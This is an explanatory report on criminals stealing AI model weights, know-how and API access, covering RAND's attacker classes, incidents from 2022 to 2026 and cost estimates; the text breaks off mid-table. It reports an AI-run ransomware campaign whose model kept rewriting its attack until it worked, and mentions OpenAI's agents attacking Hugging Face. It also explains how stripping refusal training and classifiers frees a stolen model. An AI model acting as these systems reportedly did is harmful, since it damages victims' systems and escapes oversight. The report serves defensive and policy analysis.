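# Theft of AI models and algorithms by criminals and hackers, and how developers protect against it

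## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who would steal it

AI developers are companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most earn money by selling the use of those models. Like other technology firms, they hold trade secrets, source code and customer accounts. They also hold the trained models. Each model is a file that may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a stolen copy runs as well as the original. In the narrow sense, "AI model theft" means copying that file without permission. People also use the phrase for taking the know-how behind a model, imitating a model by collecting its answers, and running a model on somebody else's account.

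Possible thieves range from hobbyists with a few free days to national intelligence agencies. Criminal groups, professional hackers working alone, and employees who have taken a bribe or hold a grudge fall in between. These middle groups have far less money and patience than a state, but there are many of them.

### The model as a file

A language model generates text by converting the words it receives into numbers, putting these through a long series of multiplications and additions, and using the result to pick the next fragment of text, over and over. Engineers design the arrangement of the calculations, called the architecture, but the multipliers come from training. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the multipliers so that the model predicts the text better. The finished multipliers are the model's parameters, or weights. RAND (2024),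 an American research organisation, also counts the biases, which are learned numbers that the model adds instead of multiplying by. This broader meaning of "weights" is the usual one.

Since the weights are only a long list of numbers, simple arithmetic gives the size of the file:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

*Concept Deep Dive*, a documentation page from the French developer Mistral AI, calculates the size of a model with 7.3 billion parameters. The model takes up 29.2 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, 14.6 at two bytes, 7.3 at one byte and 3.65 at half a byte. By the same calculation, a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

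Published models follow this rule. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters, and the software developer Simon Willison measured its download at 958.52 gigabytes (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the rest is presumably scaling factors and parts of the model that need higher precision.

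Engineers call this shrinking of the numbers quantisation, and it matters for security because a thief could take a smaller file than the one the developer guards. According to Mistral AI, storing weights at eight bits reduces quality little or not at all, and severe damage begins only below four bits. A thief who could convert the weights from the common two-byte format before copying them would therefore have a half or a quarter as much data to move. The result would still be large, and RAND treats the size of leading models as one of the defender's few natural advantages, since terabytes are easier to spot on their way out than a document.

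Size also limits who can use a stolen model. To run a model, a computer has to hold all the weights in memory. Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026) gives the example of Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 220 gigabytes and needs three graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At half a byte per parameter, it fits on one. Kimi K3 would need about twenty such chips just to load. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a well-funded criminal group could.

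### Four things to take

The weights are the largest of a developer's secrets and the easiest to confine. Those of the biggest models take up terabytes, and a careful developer keeps them only on servers, because staff seldom need to read the whole file. Anyone who copies them gets a working model at once and can run it, or train it further, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND lists only two other requirements, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Running a model was already cheap in 2024, when RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would pay that but avoid the cost of training, for which the same report cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

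Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, includes in this category new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. It excludes the weights, raw data and anything already public. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others can be spoken in a few sentences. They are found in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of staff. More valuable insights are not necessarily harder to steal. Participants in the workshop behind the report thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could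 leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen insights help the thief build models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who acquired a full year of improvements, having found none of them independently, could match the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. The gain also carries over to later models, which is why the researchers consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single set of weights. But these insights are of little use without chips, data and engineers. Most criminal groups lack all of these and would have to find a buyer who has them.

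A model's abilities can also be copied through its answers, without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. Model extraction means reconstructing some or all of a model's weights from its responses to queries. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities but not weights, so the copier needs a model of its own to train. RAND lists them as separate methods of attack, and the distinction matters because distillation is also a normal engineering practice. Developers distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones for customers. Attackers collect the questions and answers they need through the same public service that customers use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about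 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The smallest thing to steal is access to a paid AI service. A program gets this access with a key, a short string of secret characters that identifies the account to bill. The key is usually stored in a customer's software or cloud account, outside the developer's control. Researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense (*What is LLMjacking?*). The thief gets no copy of the model and loses access when the owner cancels the key. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate, driving costs to over $100,000/day*, a news report on Sysdig's findings, describes attackers who switched on models the victim had never used, which could cost the victim more than $100,000 a day.

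### RAND's scale of attackers

A measure that stops one kind of attacker may hardly slow another, so developers have to plan for specific kinds. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 sequel reprinted the definitions. Each class includes any operation roughly comparable to, or weaker than, the one its definition describes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
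|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
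| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes rank operations, so one group can appear in more than one of them. A capable criminal gang conducts an OC2 operation when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on a single developer. OC4 attackers have ten times the budget of OC3 attackers, and they also have legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which a criminal group cannot simply buy.

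RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. The levels are cumulative. SL1 requires ordinary precautions such as multifactor login and regular software updates. SL2 applies the industry's best practice throughout the organisation and keeps weights off laptops. At SL3 the developer sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and protects them with two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds protections built into hardware and has four layers, while SL5 adds a completely isolated network and has eight. RAND words its definitions less confidently at the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but that one could only "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved.

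RAND's researchers set these levels mainly by interviewing 32 experts. They listed 38 attack methods and had the experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for the method it counters. The ratings are rough averages of opinion. They are probably most reliable for criminals, since the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, although some wanted SL3 a little stricter and others a little looser.

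The ratings also refer to a single operation, which limits their use for judging the threat from criminals in particular. RAND's researchers note that the chance of at least one success rises when many groups try. As an invented example, if twenty gangs attack independently and each has a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

### Why insiders share a class with criminal gangs

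RAND puts a resentful researcher in the same class as ten professional hackers with a million dollars because protecting robustly against either takes a comparable level of investment. The researcher has almost no budget and perhaps no hacking skill, but has a pass to the building, which the hackers lack. The measures needed against the two only partly overlap, so SL3 includes everything needed against both. SL2 defences don't address insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

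Defenses against insiders and outside hackers overlap substantially because a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop is hard to distinguish from the employee on the company's servers. Developers can hinder both by letting fewer people reach the weights and having those people work through software that makes copying difficult. RAND advises developers at SL3 to assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as having a job inside the company, knowing of a software flaw that the vendor hasn't discovered, or having studied the system longer than the people who built it.

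The definition of OC3 treats gangs and insiders as separate attackers, which is a weakness because a gang can bribe an insider. The gang then adds the insider's access to its own resources and is stronger than either attacker in the definition. Both RAND reports list bribery and extortion among the methods of attack, and the later one notes that real campaigns usually chain several methods together. A developer that uses OC3 as its benchmark should plan for a gang and an insider working together as well as for each alone.

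### What criminals want

Most of these attackers want money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, puts opportunistic, financially driven criminals at the lower end of the range. Extortionists copy something secret and threaten to publish it. Weights suit this well, because once anyone can download a model, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies. Thieves who steal to resell need a buyer. Stolen access already has a black market, according to CyberInsider, but an algorithmic insight would need a rarer customer, with the means to train models. Other thieves want to use the model themselves. Some use stolen accounts for personal purposes, and some use them to get round bans or sanctions that prevent them from buying the service. A criminal who wanted a model free of any supervision would have to take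 the weights. RAND's OC3 category includes industrial espionage organisations, and a group stealing for a paying client doesn't need to run or understand what it takes. Disgruntled employees may act on a grudge alone.

Of the four, stolen access usually gives criminals the best return for their effort, because it requires no special hardware and one careless customer can be enough to provide it. Weights could be worth more, but the thief has to get terabytes out of a guarded system and then run them, sell them or persuade the developer to pay.

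## What criminals have taken so far

Most public information about thefts from AI developers comes from the thief or the victim. Thieves seeking a ransom or a buyer have reason to exaggerate, and victims have reason to play down the loss to reassure customers and investors, so the source of each claim matters. How the files got out also matters, because two of the best-known leaks in AI involved no hacker.

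### Break-ins and leaks from 2022 to 2024

In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and said it had copied a terabyte of data. Unusually for an extortion gang, it demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and make its driver software open source. Nvidia confirmed that the hackers had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to publish it, but did not confirm how much they took. The published files appeared to include source code for DLSS, an Nvidia technique that uses a neural network to sharpen video-game images. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

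In October 2022, someone stole a complete image-generation model from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. The company announced that someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, and taken proprietary software and code. The announcement did not mention weights, but an archive that soon spread over file-sharing networks also held the weights of the image generator, which NovelAI had launched only days earlier. Users who ran the files with the same settings as the paid service got the same pictures, which left little doubt that the weights were real. No ransom demand became public. The generator was a further-trained version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model with about a billion parameters. The file took up only a few gigabytes and could run on a gaming computer, so a thief would have had almost none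 of the difficulties that a frontier model presents.

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to the full set, which was more than 200 gigabytes and included models of up to 65 billion parameters. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it kept approving applicants. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model.

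Whoever leaked LLaMA and miqu almost certainly started with files that Meta and Mistral had handed out. Better server security would therefore not have prevented the leaks, and they are not evidence of what criminals can break into. Once weights are on a file-sharing network, the developer cannot recall them. Meta sent takedown requests for LLaMA, but copies stayed available.

### The TeamPCP campaign: Mercor, Mistral AI and OpenAI

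In 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP reached several AI companies within a few months by tampering with free software that the companies' programmers used. The altered software copied passwords and keys from the machines it was installed on, and the group used them to gain further access.

One early victim was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March TeamPCP planted its code in LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to show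 internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it was unclear how the group had got the data. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought that TeamPCP had started working with Lapsus$.

AI developers worried that Mercor's files would reveal how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites Wired's reporting that the hackers may have taken such material. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, while Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor. It said that the breach did not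 affect its users' data and that it was reviewing whether its own datasets had been exposed, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. None of the three said at the time that any of its secrets had been stolen. Meta's pause shows that it took the possibility seriously, though a cautious company would probably pause work with a breached supplier before knowing what had been taken.

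Even if the four terabytes are genuine, their size is a poor guide to the damage. Mercor records its contractors, and by Nolan's comparison a terabyte is about a thousand hours of video. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web, and six minutes of video for each of them would fill the four terabytes. The sensitive part, if it was there, would be the much smaller set of instructions that tell experts what to write and how to grade a model's answers. These would reveal something about how a developer improves a model after its main training, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among algorithmic insights.

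Hackers breached Mistral AI in May through TanStack, a collection of free software for building web interfaces. Days later, somebody using the TeamPCP name offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a hacking forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes the listing as about 450 repositories (project folders of code), roughly five gigabytes in total, covering training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and the software that runs the models. The seller wanted $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish everything within a week if nobody paid. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that Mistral itself could buy the code.

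Mistral admitted part of this, telling journalists that the hackers had briefly compromised a code management system, but it denied that they had reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that, according to Mistral's spokesman, the hackers got into only non-critical repositories. He also said that an extract the hackers had sent as proof contained code for managing customers, subscriptions, billing figures and data exports. Any online business has such software, and it has no bearing on how Mistral trains models. Mistral AI's security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), does not mention the repositories. It covers the poisoned versions of the company's own packages, traces the incident to one developer's device and reports "no impact on Mistral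 global infrastructure".

The claims about the number of repositories, their total size and the training code come only from the seller. Hackread found no downloadable samples in the listing, only names such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". Another name, "xformers", is also the name of a public library from Meta, so part of the archive may be software that anyone can download.

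The seller's figures of five gigabytes and 450 repositories work out to about 11 megabytes per repository, a normal size for source code. At half a byte per parameter, the whole archive could hold one model of ten billion parameters, so it cannot contain the weights of a leading model. It could contain valuable know-how, since tens of thousands of lines of code take up only a few megabytes. The $25,000 price is some evidence that it did not. A rival able to use Mistral's training methods would presumably pay far more, so either the seller had no such buyer or the material was ordinary.

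In September 2026, a seller again offered what was described as Mistral code, this time as the product of a new break-in. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the company denied a second breach and that the code looked much like the code from May. If it was the same code, the promise of a single exclusive sale was worthless. Some accounts also omit the doubts about the first listing. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports the theft of 450 repositories as fact and adds training data to the list of what was stolen.

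Hackers also reached OpenAI through the same poisoned TanStack software. OpenAI confirmed that they had compromised the devices of two employees with access to a limited set of internal code repositories, and had taken credentials for some repositories. It had seen no further attacks using these credentials. The company replaced the security certificates involved and told Mac users to update its apps, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). No demand for money was reported. Of all the cases here, this one brought criminals closest to a leading developer's own systems, though by OpenAI's account they took only credentials and no models.

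*Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. That is about a fifth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. It is also less than a tenth of the data Lapsus$ claimed to have from Mercor alone, so either the police total leaves out the Mercor data or Lapsus$ exaggerated.

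In August 2026 the police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, who they allege belonged to TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) quotes the police calling the group "a highly organised syndicate". But Help Net Security quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describing it as hard to categorise and "not especially sophisticated". He wrote that the group was dangerous because it quickly put other people's published techniques to use. If Eriksen is right, the group that got into Mistral and OpenAI was less capable than the ten seasoned professionals in RAND's OC3 class. It probably succeeded by trying a large number of targets and getting into the vulnerable ones.

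### Fireworks AI and the companies that host models

Fireworks AI runs models, mostly open-weight ones, for more than 10,000 business customers, so it holds their data and, in some cases, models they have adapted. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026.

Fireworks discovered the earlier breach on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). At first Fireworks reported that the intruders had reached only stored secrets (passwords and keys) and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it corrected this, saying the hackers had also accessed account and billing information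 and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

The later breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run their own work on them. According to Greig, the data they could see included billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who spoke of tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks did not tell reporters who was responsible.

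Neither break-in seems to have been aimed at models. Fireworks connected them with a wave of LLMjacking, and no report mentions a ransom demand. Fireworks' customers suffered the heaviest known losses. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that hackers took personal data such as names, addresses and licence numbers, and the coding company Cursor said that an intruder had started with a key Cursor had given Fireworks and gone on to publish a malicious extension, as Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports. At Notion, which makes workplace software, the hackers read chat transcripts from under one per cent of customers' workspaces, and most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular account, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

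Security researchers had warned about hosting companies two years earlier, in 2024, when a team from Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them. The team uploaded a malicious model and escaped the compartment that was supposed to separate one customer from another. Hillai Ben-Sasson, a member of the team, said that they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code" (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024).

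In November 2025 an intruder copied data about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's site for developers. The intruder took names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no passwords or payment information, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the details to write convincing fraudulent messages, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

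### ENCFORGE: destroying models for ransom

A criminal can also make money from a model without taking it. In July 2026, researchers at Sysdig described ENCFORGE, which is ransomware, or software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unscrambling them. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including the standard formats for model weights, saved stages of training and training datasets, whereas ordinary ransomware targets documents and databases.

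Sysdig attributes it to an attacker it calls JadePuffer, and had described JadePuffer's earlier campaign as the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. The attacker got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as under active attack since May 2025. Installing an update would have fixed the flaw. When the first attempt to deliver ENCFORGE failed, the model rewrote its method six times in under five and a half minutes until it worked.

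Victims with good backups can usually ignore a ransom demand, but a backup of a model in training is soon out of date. Sysdig estimates that repeating the work done since the last good copy would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 per model in computing and engineers' time. If the training data was on the same machine, the victim would have to rebuild it first. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks. Its estimate applies more to firms that adapt existing models than to developers of frontier models, whose training runs cost far more.

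Sysdig found no function in ENCFORGE for copying files out and no website for publishing stolen ones. The attackers left a contact address in the program, but Mascellino mentions no sum demanded and no named victim. This is thin evidence of harm, but it matters for defence because the attackers don't need to copy the weights out. The size of a model's weights can make theft slow and visible, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who encrypts them in place.

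### Has anyone confirmed a theft of weights?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are consistent with this if theft means a break-in, since the leaked files were ones that Meta and Mistral had given out.

The NovelAI breach is harder to reconcile with the statement. The company confirmed that someone had broken in and taken proprietary software, and its model weights were on file-sharing networks within days. The statement is true only if "confirmed" means that the victim itself named the weights, or if it covers only frontier models. The frontier-only reading is probably more useful. No developer had confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by that date, but a criminal, or at least an unknown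 intruder, had already stolen a commercial model and given it away.

Fireworks' statement of 9 November 2026 is the nearest thing to a confirmation since then. The "incomplete models" in it belonged to customers and were affected by the early-October breach. In reporting the statement, Инк lists model weights among the data compromised later that month, and Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026) includes them in its headline. But Fireworks wrote of an "impact" on these models, which could mean that the hackers copied them or only that they could have. It has not named the models or their owners. Given what Fireworks does, they were probably adapted versions of open-weight models, in which case only the adaptation was secret. With those reservations, this is the first time a company has acknowledged that financially motivated criminals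 gained access to customers' unpublished model files.

### The cases compared

| Case | What got out | Demand | What the victim confirmed | What rests on other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February 2022 (break-in) | Employee credentials, proprietary files | Lift the mining limit; open-source the drivers | Loss of both | One terabyte in all (Lapsus$) |
| NovelAI, October 2022 (break-in) | Source code, image-model weights | None known | Break-in, loss of software and code | The weights (users' tests) |
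| LLaMA, March 2023 (leak) | Weights of up to 65 billion parameters | None | Attempts to get round its approval process | Who leaked them |
| miqu, January 2024 (leak) | Compressed weights, 70 billion parameters | None | Leak by a customer's employee | Little of importance |
| Mercor, spring 2026 (break-in) | Company and user data, extent unclear | No sum reported | Breach through LiteLLM | Up to four terabytes (Lapsus$); AI developers' training secrets (press) |
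| Mistral AI, May 2026 (break-in) | Code repositories | $25,000 | Access to non-critical repositories | 450 repositories, five gigabytes, training code (seller) |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (break-in) | Credentials for some code repositories | None reported | Two employees' devices, the credentials | Nothing further |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 (break-in) | Secrets, billing data, datasets, incomplete models | None reported | All of these | Whose models they were is unknown |
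| Fireworks AI, late October 2026 (break-in) | Billing data, datasets, internal data | None reported | Intrusion through a cloud provider, further customer data affected | Tens of thousands of files (unnamed source, in Claims Journal) |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 (ransomware) | Nothing; it scrambles files in place | Contact address, no sum reported | No victim named | The whole account (Sysdig) |

### What outsiders cannot know

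Few thefts have been confirmed, which could mean that few have happened or that few have come to light. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer that misses the intrusion won't find anything missing afterwards. Even a company that investigates may be wrong for weeks about what was taken. Fireworks first said it had "no evidence" of access to customers' models, and about five weeks later admitted that the hackers had reached some. It also told Notion that only synthetic test data was affected, then confirmed six days later that the hackers had real customer chats, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Mistral closed its investigation three days after the poisoned packages appeared. Its reassurances may be correct, but an early finding that nothing important was taken deserves less weight than a later one.

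Victims that know of a theft may have no duty to disclose it. Uber's loss became public partly because American state data-breach laws, which protect personal information such as driving-licence numbers, required the company to notify state authorities. Those laws generally don't cover source code or model weights. A developer that lost only its own secrets could often keep the theft private, and would have a strong motive to do so if it had paid an extortionist.

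The thieves who become known are not typical. Extortionists and forum sellers need publicity, so their claims reach the press whether true or not. A group that stole a model for a client or for its own use would keep quiet, as would a state intelligence service.

If an extortionist published a frontier model's weights, as NovelAI's intruder did on a smaller scale, thousands of people would download the files and compare the model's answers with those of the paid service. That has not happened, which is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has stolen such weights and carried out a threat to release them. It is much weaker evidence against thefts that ended in a private sale or a paid ransom.

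## Estimating what a theft would cost the developer and society

A developer needs a rough estimate of what a theft would cost before deciding how much to spend on protection. The developer would lose part of the income it expected from being the only one to have the model, and would also have to pay to deal with the theft. Training cost measures what the thief saves rather than this loss, because a developer whose weights are copied still has a working model and everything its engineers learned while building it.

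### What the thief saves and what the developer loses

The $78 million that RAND cited was for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers seldom publish newer figures, but the amount of computing used gives a rough idea of the cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI labels this estimate speculative. It is 24 times the organisation's figure for GPT-4 and 125 times its figure for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

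DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. At the same price per operation, training Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. At GPT-4's price per operation it would have cost $1.9 billion, but computing has become cheaper since then, so the lower figure is probably closer. Both estimates leave out research. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek's $5.6 million excluded earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek can reuse that hardware for other models, so a thief doesn't save the whole sum, but still saves much more than the price of the final run.

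The developer's loss depends on how long it would have stayed ahead. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. After about four months, customers can download a comparable model anyway, so a stolen copy does the developer little further commercial harm.

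Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $500 million a month from a model, thieves publish the weights, and cheap copies take a tenth of its sales for four months. The developer would lose $200 million in sales. A tenth may be too high, since most companies would not risk running stolen software, and NovelAI kept selling its image service after its model spread across file-sharing networks. It could be too low if a rival in a country with weak enforcement sold the model openly.

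The same figures limit what a developer should pay an extortionist. Paying is worth at most the loss from publication multiplied by how much payment reduces the probability of publication. If publication would cost $200 million, and payment cuts its probability from 90 to 50 per cent, the developer should pay no more than $80 million, and less if it expects payment to attract other gangs. Payment helps only if the thief keeps their promise, which is hard to count on after the apparent second sale of Mistral's code.

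Damage to trust is harder to estimate. Meta paused its work with Mercor before anyone had established what the hackers took, so a supplier can lose business on suspicion alone. Customers of an AI service probably care more about their own data than about the developer's weights, so a theft of weights alone might drive away few of them. Investors have more reason to care about stolen weights, because they value a leading developer largely on the expectation that it will stay ahead. No developer of a frontier model has yet confirmed a theft of its weights, so no one has been able to measure how investors would react.

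Adding $50 million for investigation, rebuilt systems and delayed work brings the hypothetical loss to $250 million. If the chance of such a theft is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and a measure that halves the chance is worth $2.5 million a year to the developer. The 2 per cent is the least reliable figure because there are no past cases to calculate it from. A company that could not survive losing $250 million at once should spend more than the expected loss alone would justify.

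None of this includes harm to anyone other than the developer. If criminals use the stolen model against hospitals or banks, the developer bears little of the harm, so a company that considers only its own interest will spend less on protecting its weights than would be best for society.

### Why a stolen copy is more dangerous than a public service

Criminals already misuse AI services that anyone can sign up for. A stolen copy is worse because some of the developer's safeguards aren't part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can easily remove the rest.

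Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights in further training after its main training. Anyone who has the weights can largely undo this by training the model again on examples that reward compliance. This costs very little compared with the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and skill. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute write in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Sometimes retraining isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, the researchers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

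Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights does not get them. When government testers want to measure the most a closed American model can do, they have the classifiers switched off. A thief would in effect have that same version.

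On a paid service, the developer can watch for suspicious use. Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts it attributed to Chinese laboratories by looking at patterns across accounts. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies detect and block misuse "with mixed success", because stricter checks also make their products harder to use. A thief running the model on rented or stolen machines faces no such checks, and the developer cannot see what the thief is doing.

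A developer can close an abusive account, fix a weakness in its safeguards overnight, or withdraw a model, but it can do none of this to a copy that somebody else holds. For this reason, UK AISI calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights persistent and irreversible. A thief who publishes stolen weights creates the same risk, but when a developer publishes weights openly, defenders can use them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital or a bank, however, could not lawfully use a stolen model this way.

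The extra danger from a theft comes from the abilities that the model's safeguards would have blocked. This danger is small for writing fraudulent emails, which criminals can already do with ordinary accounts, and larger for building attacks on software or answering questions about dangerous pathogens, where developers put their strongest safeguards.

### Running a stolen one-terabyte model

Nvidia's H200, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and servers usually contain eight of them. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model fits with 128 gigabytes left over. That remaining memory has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these grow as the conversation gets longer. An attack on a company's network can take hours and millions of words, so the server could handle only a few such sessions at once.

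If the thief halved the size of each number, the weights would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on four chips, but the model would lose some quality. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least twelve chips.

Rental prices vary by provider and change quickly. The table assumes an ordinary price of $3 per chip per hour and a deliberately high one of $10, or $24 and $80 an hour for the server. It shows how long each of RAND's budgets would last if the attackers spent all of it on running the model.

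| Class of attacker | Budget | Rental time at $3 per chip-hour | Rental time at $10 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | $1,000 | 42 hours | 12 hours |
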